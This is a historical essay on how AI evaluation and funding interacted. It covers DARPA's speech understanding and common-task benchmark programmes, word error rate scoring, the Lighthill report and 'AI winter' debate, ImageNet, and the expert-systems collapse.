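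The study group had foreseen the problem. In its report, it asked for public data of known structure and warned that without such data nobody would understand the different teams' claims. Lea's employer, the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, studied whether a common task was feasible as part of its work for the programme. But the teams ended the programme on separate tasks, and in 1977 Lea was still calling for either a common test or a way of adjusting scores for difficulty.

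The programme also had no neutral tester, and the published scores come from the laboratories that built the systems. Lea's review for the armed services and the agency began in July 1977, nine months after BBN's contract ended, and he and his colleague relied on the teams' reports and on visits to their laboratories. Speech Understanding Research therefore had a benchmark of sorts but no system of evaluation. A defender of Liberman's account can fairly say that DARPA had not yet found the kind of test that would satisfy it.

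### When the money stopped, and why

The agency's contracts for the programme ran from 1971 to 1976, which rules out one account that it cut the programme after about three years. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, 1973) reports on SRI's work for the programme from 4 October 1971. BBN's first contract ended with a final report by Woods, Bates and colleagues (1974), which may explain the three-year dating, but a second contract followed, worth just over $1 million. BBN's progress report *Speech Understanding Systems* shows that the agency extended this second contract to 29 October 1976. Liberman also co-wrote the paper by Cieri and colleagues, which says the programme ran through the mid-1970s and was followed by a ten-year gap in DARPA's funding for such research.

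So the programme ran for its full five years, but nothing replaced it. At the 1977 workshop, Lieutenant Colonel David Carlstrom of DARPA spoke about its contractors and objectives, but the published summary of his talk gives no reason for the ending. One possible reason is disappointment with the results. Only one system had met the specification, at about $5 a sentence, and Wolf conceded that systems like BBN's were not ready for immediate use. He added that immediate use had never been the goal, and the 1971 specification supports his claim.

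A change in the law may have mattered as much. In 1973 Congress barred DARPA from funding research that was not directly related to military needs, and the agency's contracts began to carry more conditions. DARPA was still paying for related work in 1977. SRI was building a system that answered typed questions about naval data, and BBN was compressing speech to send it over the agency's computer network. Both projects had clearer military uses than a machine that found documents or managed travel budgets. So it seems unlikely that DARPA had stopped trusting these researchers in general, although it might have lost interest in speech understanding.

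Speech research as a whole did not run short of money either. According to Breaux and colleagues, Commander Mike Curran, a co-chairman of the workshop, told participants that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice technology and that total spending by government and industry was rising despite the "termination" of DARPA's programme. He gave no figures, and as an organiser he had reason to be optimistic. But he also noticed that money was moving from basic research to engineering, as one would expect if sponsors had found uses for simpler machines. SRI, for instance, was using a commercial recogniser of separate words and phrases to guide an industrial robot by voice.

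Harpy is difficult to fit into the crisis account. The funder had agreed to a numerical target in advance, and Harpy's error rate was half the permitted maximum, yet no new programme followed. A good score was not enough to renew support in 1976. DARPA paid for speech research again in the 1980s, and the earlier lack of a common task and a neutral tester might explain the difference, but only if the agency had stopped funding because it doubted the scores. It may equally have believed the scores and not wanted the product.

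### Lighthill and the disputed winter

Britain had a more straightforward case of a funder turning against AI. In 1973 the Science Research Council published a report on the field by Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of research on how the brain works. He objected to the ambitious work meant to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. He argued from his own reading of the field, without running any tests, that success with a particular technique was poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

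In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes much of the usual story that British support for AI then collapsed and funders elsewhere began to ask harder questions. He writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. On this account, the council had lost faith before the review, which gave that loss of faith a respectable form. Haigh mentions no regular tests that British researchers had to pass afterwards to win their funding back, so his account of the British case includes only the first two steps of the sequence, promises and a disillusioned funder.

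More broadly, Haigh disputes the idea that AI as a whole went through a "winter" between 1974 and 1980. He does not deny the broken promises, such as Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in much less than 25 years. But the number of people interested in AI kept growing. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when the winter should have been at its deepest. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age.

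The membership figures are good evidence that the field did not shrink, but they don't measure funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so membership could have tripled while grants fell. Haigh presents his figures as a first step and accepts that a few leading laboratories may have suffered when DARPA's terms became stricter. He places the real AI winter after the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, he describes that winter as a two-decade slump.

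His argument makes the second step of the sequence much narrower than the usual account requires. The Science Research Council turned against one British laboratory, and DARPA let one programme end without a successor, for reasons that may have had more to do with Congress than with broken promises. Neither decision means that funders in general had lost faith in AI. Cieri and colleagues nevertheless describe American language technology in the mid-1980s as waking from a "long hibernation during the AI winter". That is a fairly reasonable description of their field, since ten years without DARPA's support would have felt like winter to researchers who had depended on it. Haigh points out that DARPA had concentrated its money in the best-known laboratories, whose researchers were also the most likely to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs from which others learned the history of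 AI.

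## The DARPA programmes, 1981 to 1994: regular testing as the price of new money

Companies kept selling speech recognisers after DARPA left the field in 1976, and their customers needed to know which ones worked. Doddington and Schalk (1981), of Texas Instruments, compared commercial machines on one set of recordings. Their article in IEEE Spectrum was optimistic because better integrated circuits had brought practical speech recognition much closer. A year earlier, George Doddington had answered John Pierce in an article that reused Pierce's title, "Whither Speech Recognition?". He argued that a recogniser could be useful long before it understood speech as well as a person does.

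David Pallett worked on testing speech recognisers at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). He published a general model for such tests in 1985 and later based DARPA's tests on it. By February 1986 he also had a benchmark that used Texas Instruments recordings of 20 words and the alphabet. He went on to play a large part in DARPA's new speech programme, so some of its methods came from someone who was already comparing recognisers when it began.

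### Sears, Wayne and their superiors

Liberman and Kenneth Church credit Charles Wayne with restoring DARPA's funding. Koch and Peterson trace the idea of competitive testing to Wayne's predecessor, Commander Allen Sears. In their account, Sears had only a small budget in 1985, and DARPA considered speech recognition a risky investment. He proposed that research groups compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard, so that DARPA could see immediately what it had paid for. Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw the promise of this and organised the first contest in 1987.

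DARPA's workshop proceedings give Sears a larger part than either account. According to *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a February 1986 workshop, Sears was the programme manager and put Pallett in charge of performance evaluation. A draft on evaluation dated 6 December 1985 was already in circulation. Sears was still the manager in March 1987, when BBN reported the first test results. The 1987 volume of *Speech Recognition* calls that test a dress rehearsal for October. *Speech and Natural Language*, the proceedings of a February 1989 workshop, lists Wayne as programme manager. So Sears started the tests, and Wayne continued them and brought researchers on language understanding into the same meetings, and people who joined the programme later would naturally remember it as Wayne's.

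Neither manager could expect his superiors to judge the research themselves, but Sears's proposal gave them a percentage to compare with the previous year's. A falling error rate is also easy to show other parts of the government that might want the technology. However, the evidence that DARPA's leadership needed persuading comes from later recollections. The workshop proceedings describe plans and progress, not arguments inside the agency.

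Koch and Peterson also write that the winner of the competition would get the grant. Sears may have proposed such a winner-takes-all contest, but DARPA didn't run the programme that way. He told the 1986 workshop that the essence of the programme was cooperation, and that he expected each group to adopt whatever worked, whoever had invented it. Fred Jelinek of IBM, a guest at the workshop, warned that the "not-invented-here syndrome" would be hard to break. BBN already had a contract, whose number dates it to the 1985 fiscal year, and Carnegie Mellon was still in the programme two years after supposedly losing the first contest.

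### The common task method, step by step

Most of the details of the early rounds come from two sets of notes for participants. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the plan for the first round, and *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) described how it went and what NIST changed afterwards. The method had six steps.

1. The funder, the tester and the researchers agree on a task. DARPA's was "resource management", in which someone asks a computer about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN wrote more than 2,000 sentences for it, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them.
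2. The tester circulates a plan in advance. Pallett discussed the draft of December 1985 with five research groups during the summer of 1986 and then wrote a fuller outline for a meeting that autumn.
3. Everyone gets the same training data, which was about half of the recordings. For systems that learned one person's voice, there were 600 sentences from each of 12 speakers. For systems that had to work for anybody, there were 40 sentences from each of 80 speakers.
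4. The tester keeps the other recordings back until just before the test. NIST sent out the first test sentences in the last week of February 1987, for a workshop that began on 24 March.
5. Everyone uses the same scoring program, which the tester supplies. Researchers also hand over what their systems printed, so that the tester can check the scores.
6. Researchers explain their methods to the funder and to one another when they report the results. They had to describe their computers, the design of their systems and any grammar that limited which sentences the system would consider.

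The first round fell well short of this description. NIST had no scoring program yet, so each laboratory scored its own results in March 1987 and then sent the data to NIST. By October NIST had its own program, which combined the best features of programs written by BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

The test data were also not completely new to the systems. NIST held back the recordings, but both laboratories had the text of every sentence in the task, and some of their grammars fitted those sentences, including the ones in the test. Under Pallett's rules, researchers could not tune a system on the test recordings, but they could reuse them to compare grammars, algorithms and much else. Pallett admitted that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test material.

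The researchers also had a say in how hard the test was. The original plan called for 1,200 test sentences for each kind of system. In January 1987 the laboratories, NIST and the DARPA manager agreed on 100, partly because the computers were so slow. BBN wanted a full set of training sentences for any speaker in its test, and NIST chose the speakers accordingly. For another part of the test, Carnegie Mellon asked for sentences that took less than six seconds to read, and NIST left out the longer ones. DARPA had the final say, but it did not simply impose the evaluation, because the researchers being tested had spent months helping to write it.

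For the other part of the test, three people visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences each into a microphone. This was a demonstration in which the laboratory chose neither the speaker nor the words, so it could not pick ones that suited its system. In March the systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five sentences in half an hour, and the visitors recorded the rest. The error rates were similar to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers whom laboratories used in their own demonstrations. These results supported Pierce's suspicion that demonstrations made systems look better than they were. NIST dropped the visits in 1988 because they took too much work.

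### Word error rate

The scoring program compared the words that the system printed with the N words that the speaker had read. It worked out the word error rate from the numbers of substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose that someone reads "Is the carrier in San Diego now". DARPA's rules treated San Diego as one word, so the sentence has six. The system prints "Is carrier in San Diego and how". It has lost "the", added "and" and replaced "now" with "how", so

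WER = (1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 50 per cent.

The system still got four of the six words right, or 67 per cent. The percentage of correct words and the error rate don't add up to 100, because an added word counts as an error without reducing the number of correct words. A system that adds enough words can have an error rate above 100 per cent.

Small scoring conventions affected the results. BBN's system stored San Diego as two words, so the scoring program could have counted two errors for a name the system had recognised correctly, and NIST had to make everybody use the same list of 991 words. Until June 1988, printing the wrong one of two words that sound alike counted as an error. From then on, NIST accepted either word if the system had no grammar to help it choose, which slightly improved scores in tests without a grammar. All words also counted equally, although the word missing from a good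 system's output was often "the", and the sentence usually meant the same without it. The semantic error rate that DARPA had used for Harpy would not have counted such mistakes.

Matching the two sentences raised a subtler problem. The program looked for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. A correct match carried no penalty, and a deletion plus an insertion carried a larger one than a substitution. When the output is mostly wrong, some words line up by luck. Melvyn Hunt, of the NRC in Ottawa, simulated this for eight-word sentences and a 1,000-word vocabulary. Hunt's figures imply that the program would report an error rate of about 154 per cent for a very poor recogniser whose true rate was 181 per cent. For a good one, it would be off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the bias mattered only for systems too inaccurate to be useful.

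### What the first contests measured

According to Koch and Peterson, a statistical system from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon in the 1987 contest. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively. BBN's system, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, then looks for the words most likely to have produced the speech it is given.

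Carnegie Mellon's system of the time, ANGEL, was only partly rule-based. Rules found the places in a recording where a sound might begin and end, and more than 150 others generated variant pronunciations, such as "Columbia" with three syllables or with four. But the system also gave each possible sound a probability, using classifiers that researchers had fitted to hand-labelled speech, partly by drawing the boundaries between sounds on a screen. Its search for words adapted the method used in Harpy. BBN did not rely on statistics alone either, and called its project "Multiple Knowledge Sources for Speech Recognition". The two groups differed mostly in how much the researchers decided by looking at speech themselves and how much they left to an automatic procedure.

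The two systems weren't tested on the same sentences either. BBN had trained its system on the voices of the four people who read its 100 test sentences. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences, read by ten people whose voices its system hadn't been trained on, which is a much harder task. Only the visitors' sentences allowed a closer comparison, and for those BBN adapted its system to each visitor with ten extra sentences. A narrow win under these conditions is weak evidence of which method was better.

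NIST made the comparison fairer in June 1988. *June 1988 Benchmark Tests* reports that NIST tested both kinds of system on the same 300 sentences and, for the first time, used a standard grammar. Eight of the 12 test speakers were also among the 80 in the training data for systems meant to work for any speaker, so researchers agreed to train those systems on the other 72. Pallett writes only that NIST sent the material to "several sites", which is consistent with the figure of five new teams but doesn't confirm it.

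Carnegie Mellon no longer depended on the older approach by then. In April 1988 it reported results for SPHINX, a system by Kai-Fu Lee that also used hidden Markov models. That change is better evidence for the statistical method than the score of March 1987, because a laboratory that had long worked on another approach had adopted it. The test alone probably didn't cause the change, since SPHINX was Lee's dissertation research and may well have begun before the first contest.

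The table gives error rates on the resource management task. The BYBLOS figures come from *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988), and the SPHINX figures from *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Hwang, 1989).

| Result | Grammar | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the best, October 1987 | Yes | 6.5% |
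| Typical of the worst, October 1987 | None | 154.5% |
| BYBLOS, April 1988 | Tightest of three | 1.4% |
| BYBLOS, April 1988 | Middle | 7.5% |
| BYBLOS, April 1988 | Loosest | 32.4% |
| SPHINX, February 1989 | Standard | 4% |
| SPHINX, February 1989 | None | 18% |

The choice of grammar changed BBN's error rate more than twentyfold with the same recogniser. Quoting only the 1.4 per cent figure would have given a funder a very misleading idea of how well the machine recognised speech. DARPA's earlier speech programme had ended with the same difficulty. Researchers now had to report results both with the standard grammar, which left an average of about 60 possible words at each point, and with no grammar, which left about 1,000.

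SPHINX's figures are impressive because the system, unlike BYBLOS, had not learned the speaker's voice in advance. Its earlier results deserve more caution. *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* explains that Lee tested it on 150 sentences from the two 1987 rounds, which had been in circulation for months. The training data also included 25 speakers from the part of the collection that NIST had meant to keep for tests.

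In the final report on its contract, BBN told DARPA that BYBLOS had achieved the highest accuracy to date on the government's standard test. Laboratories had long been able to call their own systems the best, but DARPA could now check such claims against test scores.

### From reading aloud to travel and translation

By early 1989 some researchers thought that the test measured the wrong thing. The February workshop was the first to bring together all of DARPA's speech and language groups. *Overview of the DARPA Speech and Natural Language Workshop* (Hirshman, 1989) describes a heated evening meeting that Doddington called to discuss new data. Researchers who worked on conventional speech recognition wanted to keep scoring the transcript. Those who built systems that answered spoken questions wanted to score whether the system did what the speaker asked, even if it had misheard a word. By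 the next day participants seemed to agree on travel planning as a suitable task. The researchers who used the test, as well as the funder, were now deciding what counted as progress.

The travel task was harder for recognisers, since people made up their own questions instead of reading prepared ones. In the test of early 1992, BBN had the lowest word error rate, at 9.6 per cent. The best rates for resource management were lower, but DARPA kept moving to harder tasks as error rates fell, so the scores measure progress only within a single task.

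DARPA added translation to the programme about a quarter of a century after the ALPAC report. Between 1992 and 1994 it tested three systems it was funding. IBM's Candide translated French using statistics drawn largely from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Pangloss, a joint project of three universities, translated Spanish, and Dragon Systems' LingStat translated Japanese. Word error rate was no use because a sentence has many good translations, and a system may produce one that the tester did not think of. DARPA therefore relied on human readers, as John Carroll had in 1966. Some judged whether the English read well (fluency) and how much of the meaning of a professional translation it preserved (adequacy). Others answered questions about the translated texts.

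The tests also included commercial systems and human translators, so that DARPA could compare its own projects with them. Candide's English was more fluent than that of Systran, an established commercial system, but it conveyed less of the meaning. Carroll had found that his two scores were so closely correlated that one would be enough for most purposes. Candide's results show the risk of relying on one score, because a program that learns what English usually looks like can become fluent faster than it becomes accurate.

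These tests were slow and expensive because they needed human readers. A speech group could run NIST's scoring program whenever it liked, but a translation group had no cheap way to get a new adequacy score the day after it changed its system.

### Back in first grade

Speech researchers disliked the arrangement at first. One complained to Liberman that it was like being "in first grade again", with somebody else setting the work and repeatedly testing them on it. The complaint was reasonable, because these senior scientists had previously chosen their own problems and judged their own results. Koch and Peterson think the shortage of money made them accept the arrangement.

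Once researchers had the data and the scoring program on their own computers, they could change one part of a speech system, run the same sentences again and see whether the error rate fell. This gave them another reason to test, since by Reddy's estimate a system had at least a million possible designs. DARPA had used the six-monthly tests mainly to see which group was ahead. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year ended up running them constantly, because with hourly tests they could find out the same day whether a new idea worked.

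After enough attempts, some changes may help only with the sentences in the test. NIST guarded against this by keeping some recordings in reserve. It decided not to use its main evaluation sets in June 1988, then released some for the two rounds of 1989 and held back the rest. The official test then served as a check on the unofficial ones, and it became more useful as researchers tested themselves more often, because there was more overfitting to catch.

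### Why the error rates fell

The tests probably do not account for all of the improvement after 1987. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too slow and recordings too scarce to show what the models could do. By the late 1980s faster computers and larger collections of speech were available, so error rates would probably have fallen somewhat under any system of funding. IBM had combined statistical models with automatic scoring years earlier, without DARPA.

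A 1989 experiment shows that modelling and computing power could produce a large gain in accuracy without any change in how the funder ran its tests. An AT&T group working on the resource management task with the standard grammar varied how finely its system described each state of the model, from a single statistical curve to a mixture of as many as 256. Accuracy rose from 61 to 90 per cent, then to 93 when the model allowed for neighbouring sounds. The experiment does not isolate a single cause, because finer descriptions need more computing and more recordings to estimate them from.

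The effect of the data is harder to separate from that of the tests. DARPA paid for recordings because it wanted a common task, and laboratories used the same recordings to train their systems. Otherwise, a laboratory that wanted thousands of sentences from dozens of speakers would have had to record them itself. If more data was the main cause, DARPA's programme still deserves much of the credit, though more for providing the recordings than for ranking the systems.

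The tests probably helped most by getting researchers to drop ideas that didn't work sooner than they otherwise would have. Carnegie Mellon and BBN disagreed about how much a machine should learn for itself, and earlier disagreements of that kind in AI had lasted for decades. A shared score made it harder to keep defending the losing side. Nobody can say how many years this saved, because there was no comparable group of speech laboratories with the same computers and data but without the tests.

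### Trust in the researchers, or a need for the technology

DARPA had been paying for speech recognition for more than a year before the first common test in March 1987. This is hard to reconcile with Liberman's account, which requires the tests to have brought the money back. By February 1986 researchers from nine organisations were reporting to DARPA's speech workshop, and Dragon Systems had just joined them. BBN's contract was older still. In the account's defence, the December 1985 draft shows that evaluation was part of the plan almost from the start. A promise to be tested may have been enough to secure the first grants, and would still have been a condition of the money.

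But DARPA had another reason to spend. Japan had started a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build supercomputers for AI, and according to Koch and Peterson, this led DARPA to invest $1 billion in its Strategic Computing programme. The evaluation draft was a Strategic Computing document, which links the return of speech research to rivalry with Japan. That rivalry did not depend on speech researchers regaining credibility. Attendees at the 1986 workshop from the CIA, the National Security Agency and military laboratories also had obvious uses for speech recognition.

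DARPA's own work on written language counts against Church and Hestness's claim that only a programme with regular testing could have found money at the time. In February 1989, when Beth Sundheim of the Naval Ocean Systems Center presented a workshop paper on evaluating text-understanding systems by task, the evaluation was still being planned, but DARPA was already sponsoring groups in the field. Under Strategic Computing, which had an enormous budget, programme managers judged some AI projects by how nervous the speaker looked. The claim is more believable for speech recognition alone, because Pierce's letter had damaged the field's reputation and it had to fight for a small budget.

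The stronger argument for the tests is that speech research kept growing in the late 1980s, after the money had returned, even as the market for expert systems collapsed and the unconditional grants that AI researchers were used to began to disappear. More than 45 people attended the 1986 workshop, and about 120 came to each of the two in 1989, though these also covered written language. DARPA's record of the October meeting mentions how many came from AT&T, which had no DARPA contract to protect. Statistical methods and military interest must have helped, but a manager in speech research could also answer doubts about progress by showing a falling error rate, which managers in other parts of AI could not do.

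So the need for the technology probably reopened the budget, and the tests helped speech recognition get and keep a share of it. This is a weaker version of Liberman's sequence, because the evaluation comes after the first new money instead of before it. The last step also holds only for the field as a whole. DARPA seems to have kept funding the field because scores were improving, but there is no sign that it cut the grant of whoever came last.

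By the end of the period, the funder was even less of an outsider imposing tests. Weinstein (1994) records that George Doddington managed the human language technology programme in March 1994. Doddington had compared commercial recognisers at Texas Instruments in 1981, before DARPA returned to the field.

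## The spread of benchmarks to 2021: evaluation without a funding crisis

Doddington's comparison of commercial speech recognisers belonged to an older tradition. Engineers and buyers had been testing machines on shared tasks since about 1960, a quarter of a century before DARPA's first speech contest, usually without pressure from a disappointed funder. Their reasons suggest what besides a funder's loss of confidence can lead to testing. The collapse of the expert systems business in the late 1980s provides another check on Liberman's account. Investors did lose faith in that case, so if the account is right, regular outside testing should have followed.

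### Telephone tickets and shared handwriting

Around 1960, telephone operators wrote the details of each long-distance call on a ticket, and clerks copied the tickets onto punched cards for billing. Bell Laboratories wanted a machine to do the copying. Highleyman (2017) recalls in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* that he was assigned to build it and that the work became his thesis in the early 1960s.

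His scanner divided each handwritten digit into a grid of 12 by 12 squares and recorded it as 144 ones and zeros, x₁ to x₁₄₄. To choose between two digits, such as 2 and 3, the machine worked out

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₄₄x₁₄₄

and picked one digit if the sum was positive and the other if it was negative. Ten digits make 45 pairs, so it needed 45 sets of weights. Highleyman adjusted the weights on half of his samples, which came from fifty people, and tested the machine on the other half. It got 73 per cent right. Bell Laboratories decided that this was too inaccurate for commercial use and ended the project. Nobody had stopped believing Highleyman. His employer gave up on the method because it believed his figure.

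The data remained in use after the project ended. Highleyman and a colleague, L. A. Kamentsky, had collected 1,800 characters, a full set of letters and digits from each of 50 people. Orr and Kang (2024) explain in *AI as a Sport* that several laboratories had proposed ways of reading characters by then, but only the inventors had tested them. When Highleyman and Kamentsky tried a method by Bledsoe and Browning on their own data, it was 19.6 per cent accurate, whereas its inventors had reported 78.4 per cent. The inventors may not have exaggerated, since some people's handwriting is much harder to read than others', but a laboratory's score on its own samples was a poor guide to how its method would do on anyone else's.

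Other laboratories asked for the data, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail a copy to anyone who paid for copying and postage. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Bledsoe used the data, fitting his system to samples from 40 of the writers and testing it on samples from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first recorded split between training and test data, although Highleyman remembers holding back half of his own samples around the same time.

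The demand for this test came from researchers who could not tell whose method was better. In 1967 a committee of the engineers' society IEEE asked George Nagy to find out whether the field wanted more such data. He answered that universities, manufacturers and government laboratories thought such data long overdue (reproduced in Nagy 2010, *Document Systems Analysis*). Highleyman's data had drawn more than 50 requests by then. Yet the committee did not advertise its first six data sets until January 1972, and by June 1973 it had sold 60 copies. Buyers scored their own systems, and no grant or contract depended on the result. Researchers could organise shared data themselves, but only slowly, and they did not go on to create an evaluation regime.

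### The government as a customer

Computer purchasing produced a system of evaluation without a crisis. From 1962, a company called Auerbach published reports comparing computers on standard tasks, so that buyers didn't have to weigh every feature of every machine, according to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Lewis and Crews (1985), in *The Evolution of Benchmarking as a Computer Performance Evaluation Technique*, trace the practice from those reports to proposals for libraries of standard test programs.

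The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Benchmarking ADP Systems in the Competitive Procurement Environment* (1977) describe how an American government agency should test computers before buying one. The agency first worked out what the computer would have to do over its lifetime, often five to ten years. It then assembled programs that represented this work and set a maximum running time. Each competing manufacturer ran the programs on the machine it was offering while the agency's staff watched. The bureau warned agencies not to pick programs just because they were easy to prepare. Manufacturers received the programs in advance, so they could prepare more than a speech laboratory tested on recordings it had never heard.

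By 1982 benchmarking was the most common way for the federal government to choose between computers. GAO's *Benchmarking* (1982), a study by Congress's auditors, found that no other technique both compared different machines reliably and was generally acceptable to the companies selling them. A buyer spending millions of dollars has reason to check the seller's figures even if the seller has never misled anyone. The complaints on record are about too much testing. A government commission objected to the cost in 1972, and in 1982 GAO wanted to discourage benchmarks for equipment contracts worth less than $2 million.

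It is unclear whether David Pallett drew on these guidelines when he designed DARPA's speech tests, but he worked at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which had published a first version of them in 1975.

### A conference that spread and one that failed

NIST extended its testing from speech to document search with the Text Retrieval Conference of the 1990s, which Raji and colleagues list among the projects that followed DARPA's common task method. Research groups searched the same documents for answers to the same queries, and NIST assessed the results. The conference spread a method that had already worked elsewhere, and it did not depend on a new loss of faith among funders of search research. Liberman had noticed that groups did not need a grant to take part in tests of this kind. An unfunded group could still get data, a fair comparison with its rivals and perhaps a publication.

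Those rewards have limits, as NIST discovered when it tried to repeat the approach. In 1997, with money from the Department of Defense, it planned a related conference on searching scanned paper documents. According to Nagy's slides, the material was about 68,000 pages, a year's issues of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Participants would have received 2,000 pages for training and another 10,000 for a test of 100 queries.

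NIST cancelled the conference in 1998 because it had found no organised community of researchers left in character recognition, only a few companies in a shrinking market that had little motivation to take part. The search researchers were not working on the problem either. Besides a sponsor and a neutral tester, a voluntary test needs researchers who already want to compete with one another. DARPA could count on its speech groups to take part because it was paying them.

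### ImageNet

Computer vision had plenty of such researchers by 2010. A group of academics including Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, the benchmark that did most to turn the field towards neural networks. They wanted a much broader collection of pictures than any existing one, and Li later described the project as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. When they introduced ImageNet in 2009, it had 20 times as many categories as the most popular benchmarks and 100 times as many images.

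*Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, describes how researchers built ImageNet. They took nouns from a dictionary-like database, searched the internet for pictures of each one, and paid about 49,000 people from 167 countries, through Amazon's online labour market, to check whether the pictures matched. The yearly ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used only 1,000 of the categories, and 118 of those were dog breeds. Some researchers at the time were interested in telling many similar things apart, but nobody is quite sure why the organisers chose these categories.

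None of this was a response to a disappointed funder. Other popular tests of the period also began with researchers or companies. In 1987, the year of DARPA's first speech contest, David Aha, a doctoral student in California, put a collection of data sets online so that anyone could compare learning methods. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of how its customers would rate films, and 5,169 teams entered.

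ImageNet did affect where money went. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989. The main difference was its size, which graphics chips had made practical. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who had designed the earlier network, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Neural networks had been out of favour for about a decade, and their supporters regained credibility through a test. But Google had already started its own neural network group in 2011, and neither company had made its support conditional on a score.

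Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet also reversed the original purpose of the common task method, which was to protect funders from being misled by glamour. DARPA's tasks were narrow and practical, so a score on them was hard to mistake for a broader achievement. Researchers cited ImageNet scores as progress towards machines that could see, or even towards general-purpose AI, and on this view the method became a source of glamour. The objection applies to the claims people based on the scores, not to AlexNet's lead over its rivals on the same pictures.

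### Expert systems: a crisis without a test

Expert systems, which used rules taken from human specialists, were the great commercial hope of AI in the 1980s. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates that companies were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985. Digital Equipment used an expert system to configure its minicomputers, and firms such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold tools for building others.

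The systems were expensive to build and maintain, and unreliable outside the cases their builders had foreseen. Koch and Peterson describe a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs because no one had written a rule to exclude it. Senator adds that even a correct diagnosis saved little time, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. By the end of the decade, investors had left and the generous research grants were disappearing too.

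This is the clearest example of the first two steps in the history of AI, but no outside body then made expert systems pass regular tests to win back support. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, did call for better evaluation in 1984 as president of AAAI, and Paul Cohen and Adele Howe set out how to do it in 1988. The nearest thing to such testing that Senator describes is a conference that AAAI started in 1989, which accepted only applications already in use. That filter was sensible, but it involved no common task or score, and AAAI was not an outside body. Meanwhile, businesses absorbed the useful parts of the technology into ordinary software, such as Oracle's databases, where customers would not have to care whether they counted as AI.

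Koch and Peterson would answer that a test did follow the collapse, though for other methods. They argue that the collapse cleared the way for DARPA to reorganise AI research around benchmarks. The collapse may well have helped benchmarks to spread, since grants afterwards tended to go to specific applications, which are easier to score than general theories of intelligence. But it cannot explain how DARPA's speech tests began, because the agency's evaluation plan dates from December 1985, when companies were still investing heavily in expert systems.

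Senator applies this history to large language models. He counts 264 papers with the term in their titles at AAAI's 2025 conference, up from one in 2022, and notes that corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024. He thinks a boom can end in disillusionment (as the 1980s boom did), a gradual return to realistic expectations, or success on the scale of the internet. He advises researchers to be careful with their claims, treat a new technique as one component of a larger system, and start from what customers need.

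His list does not include outside testing, so his advice depends on self-restraint, which has a poor record. In 1984, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two of the best-known people in AI, warned the public that expert systems were old technology with limited intelligence, but the boom continued.

### How language researchers remember the change

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, about two thirds of them academics. The older ones remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables. Everyone at a conference knew everyone else, and researchers judged one another's small demonstrations by whether any machine had done such a thing before.

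Many of them dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, a decade or more after DARPA's first speech contest. They were probably remembering research on written language, which took up regular scoring later than speech recognition did. They also seem to idealise the earlier period slightly, since DARPA's 1971 speech programme had numerical targets.

One interviewee credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. This person said that the agency had previously paid for wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but that under Tether it told researchers "show me the metrics" every year. Others named Charles Wayne and Allen Sears, the managers of the 1980s. If the first account is right, DARPA made scores a general condition of its language grants at a time when none of the interviewees reported a funding crisis. A new director's management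 preferences would be enough to explain it. But this account is one person's memory, and even agreement among the interviewees would not settle the point, because the interviewers chose them for variety and through personal recommendations.

Some interviewees attributed the spread of benchmarks to the growth of the field. As newcomers arrived from statistics and machine learning, researchers could no longer keep track of progress through people they knew. The number of authors at the main computational linguistics venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. This explanation fits rather well with Porter's idea that formal rules take over in a society of strangers, and it does not depend on the field having broken its promises.

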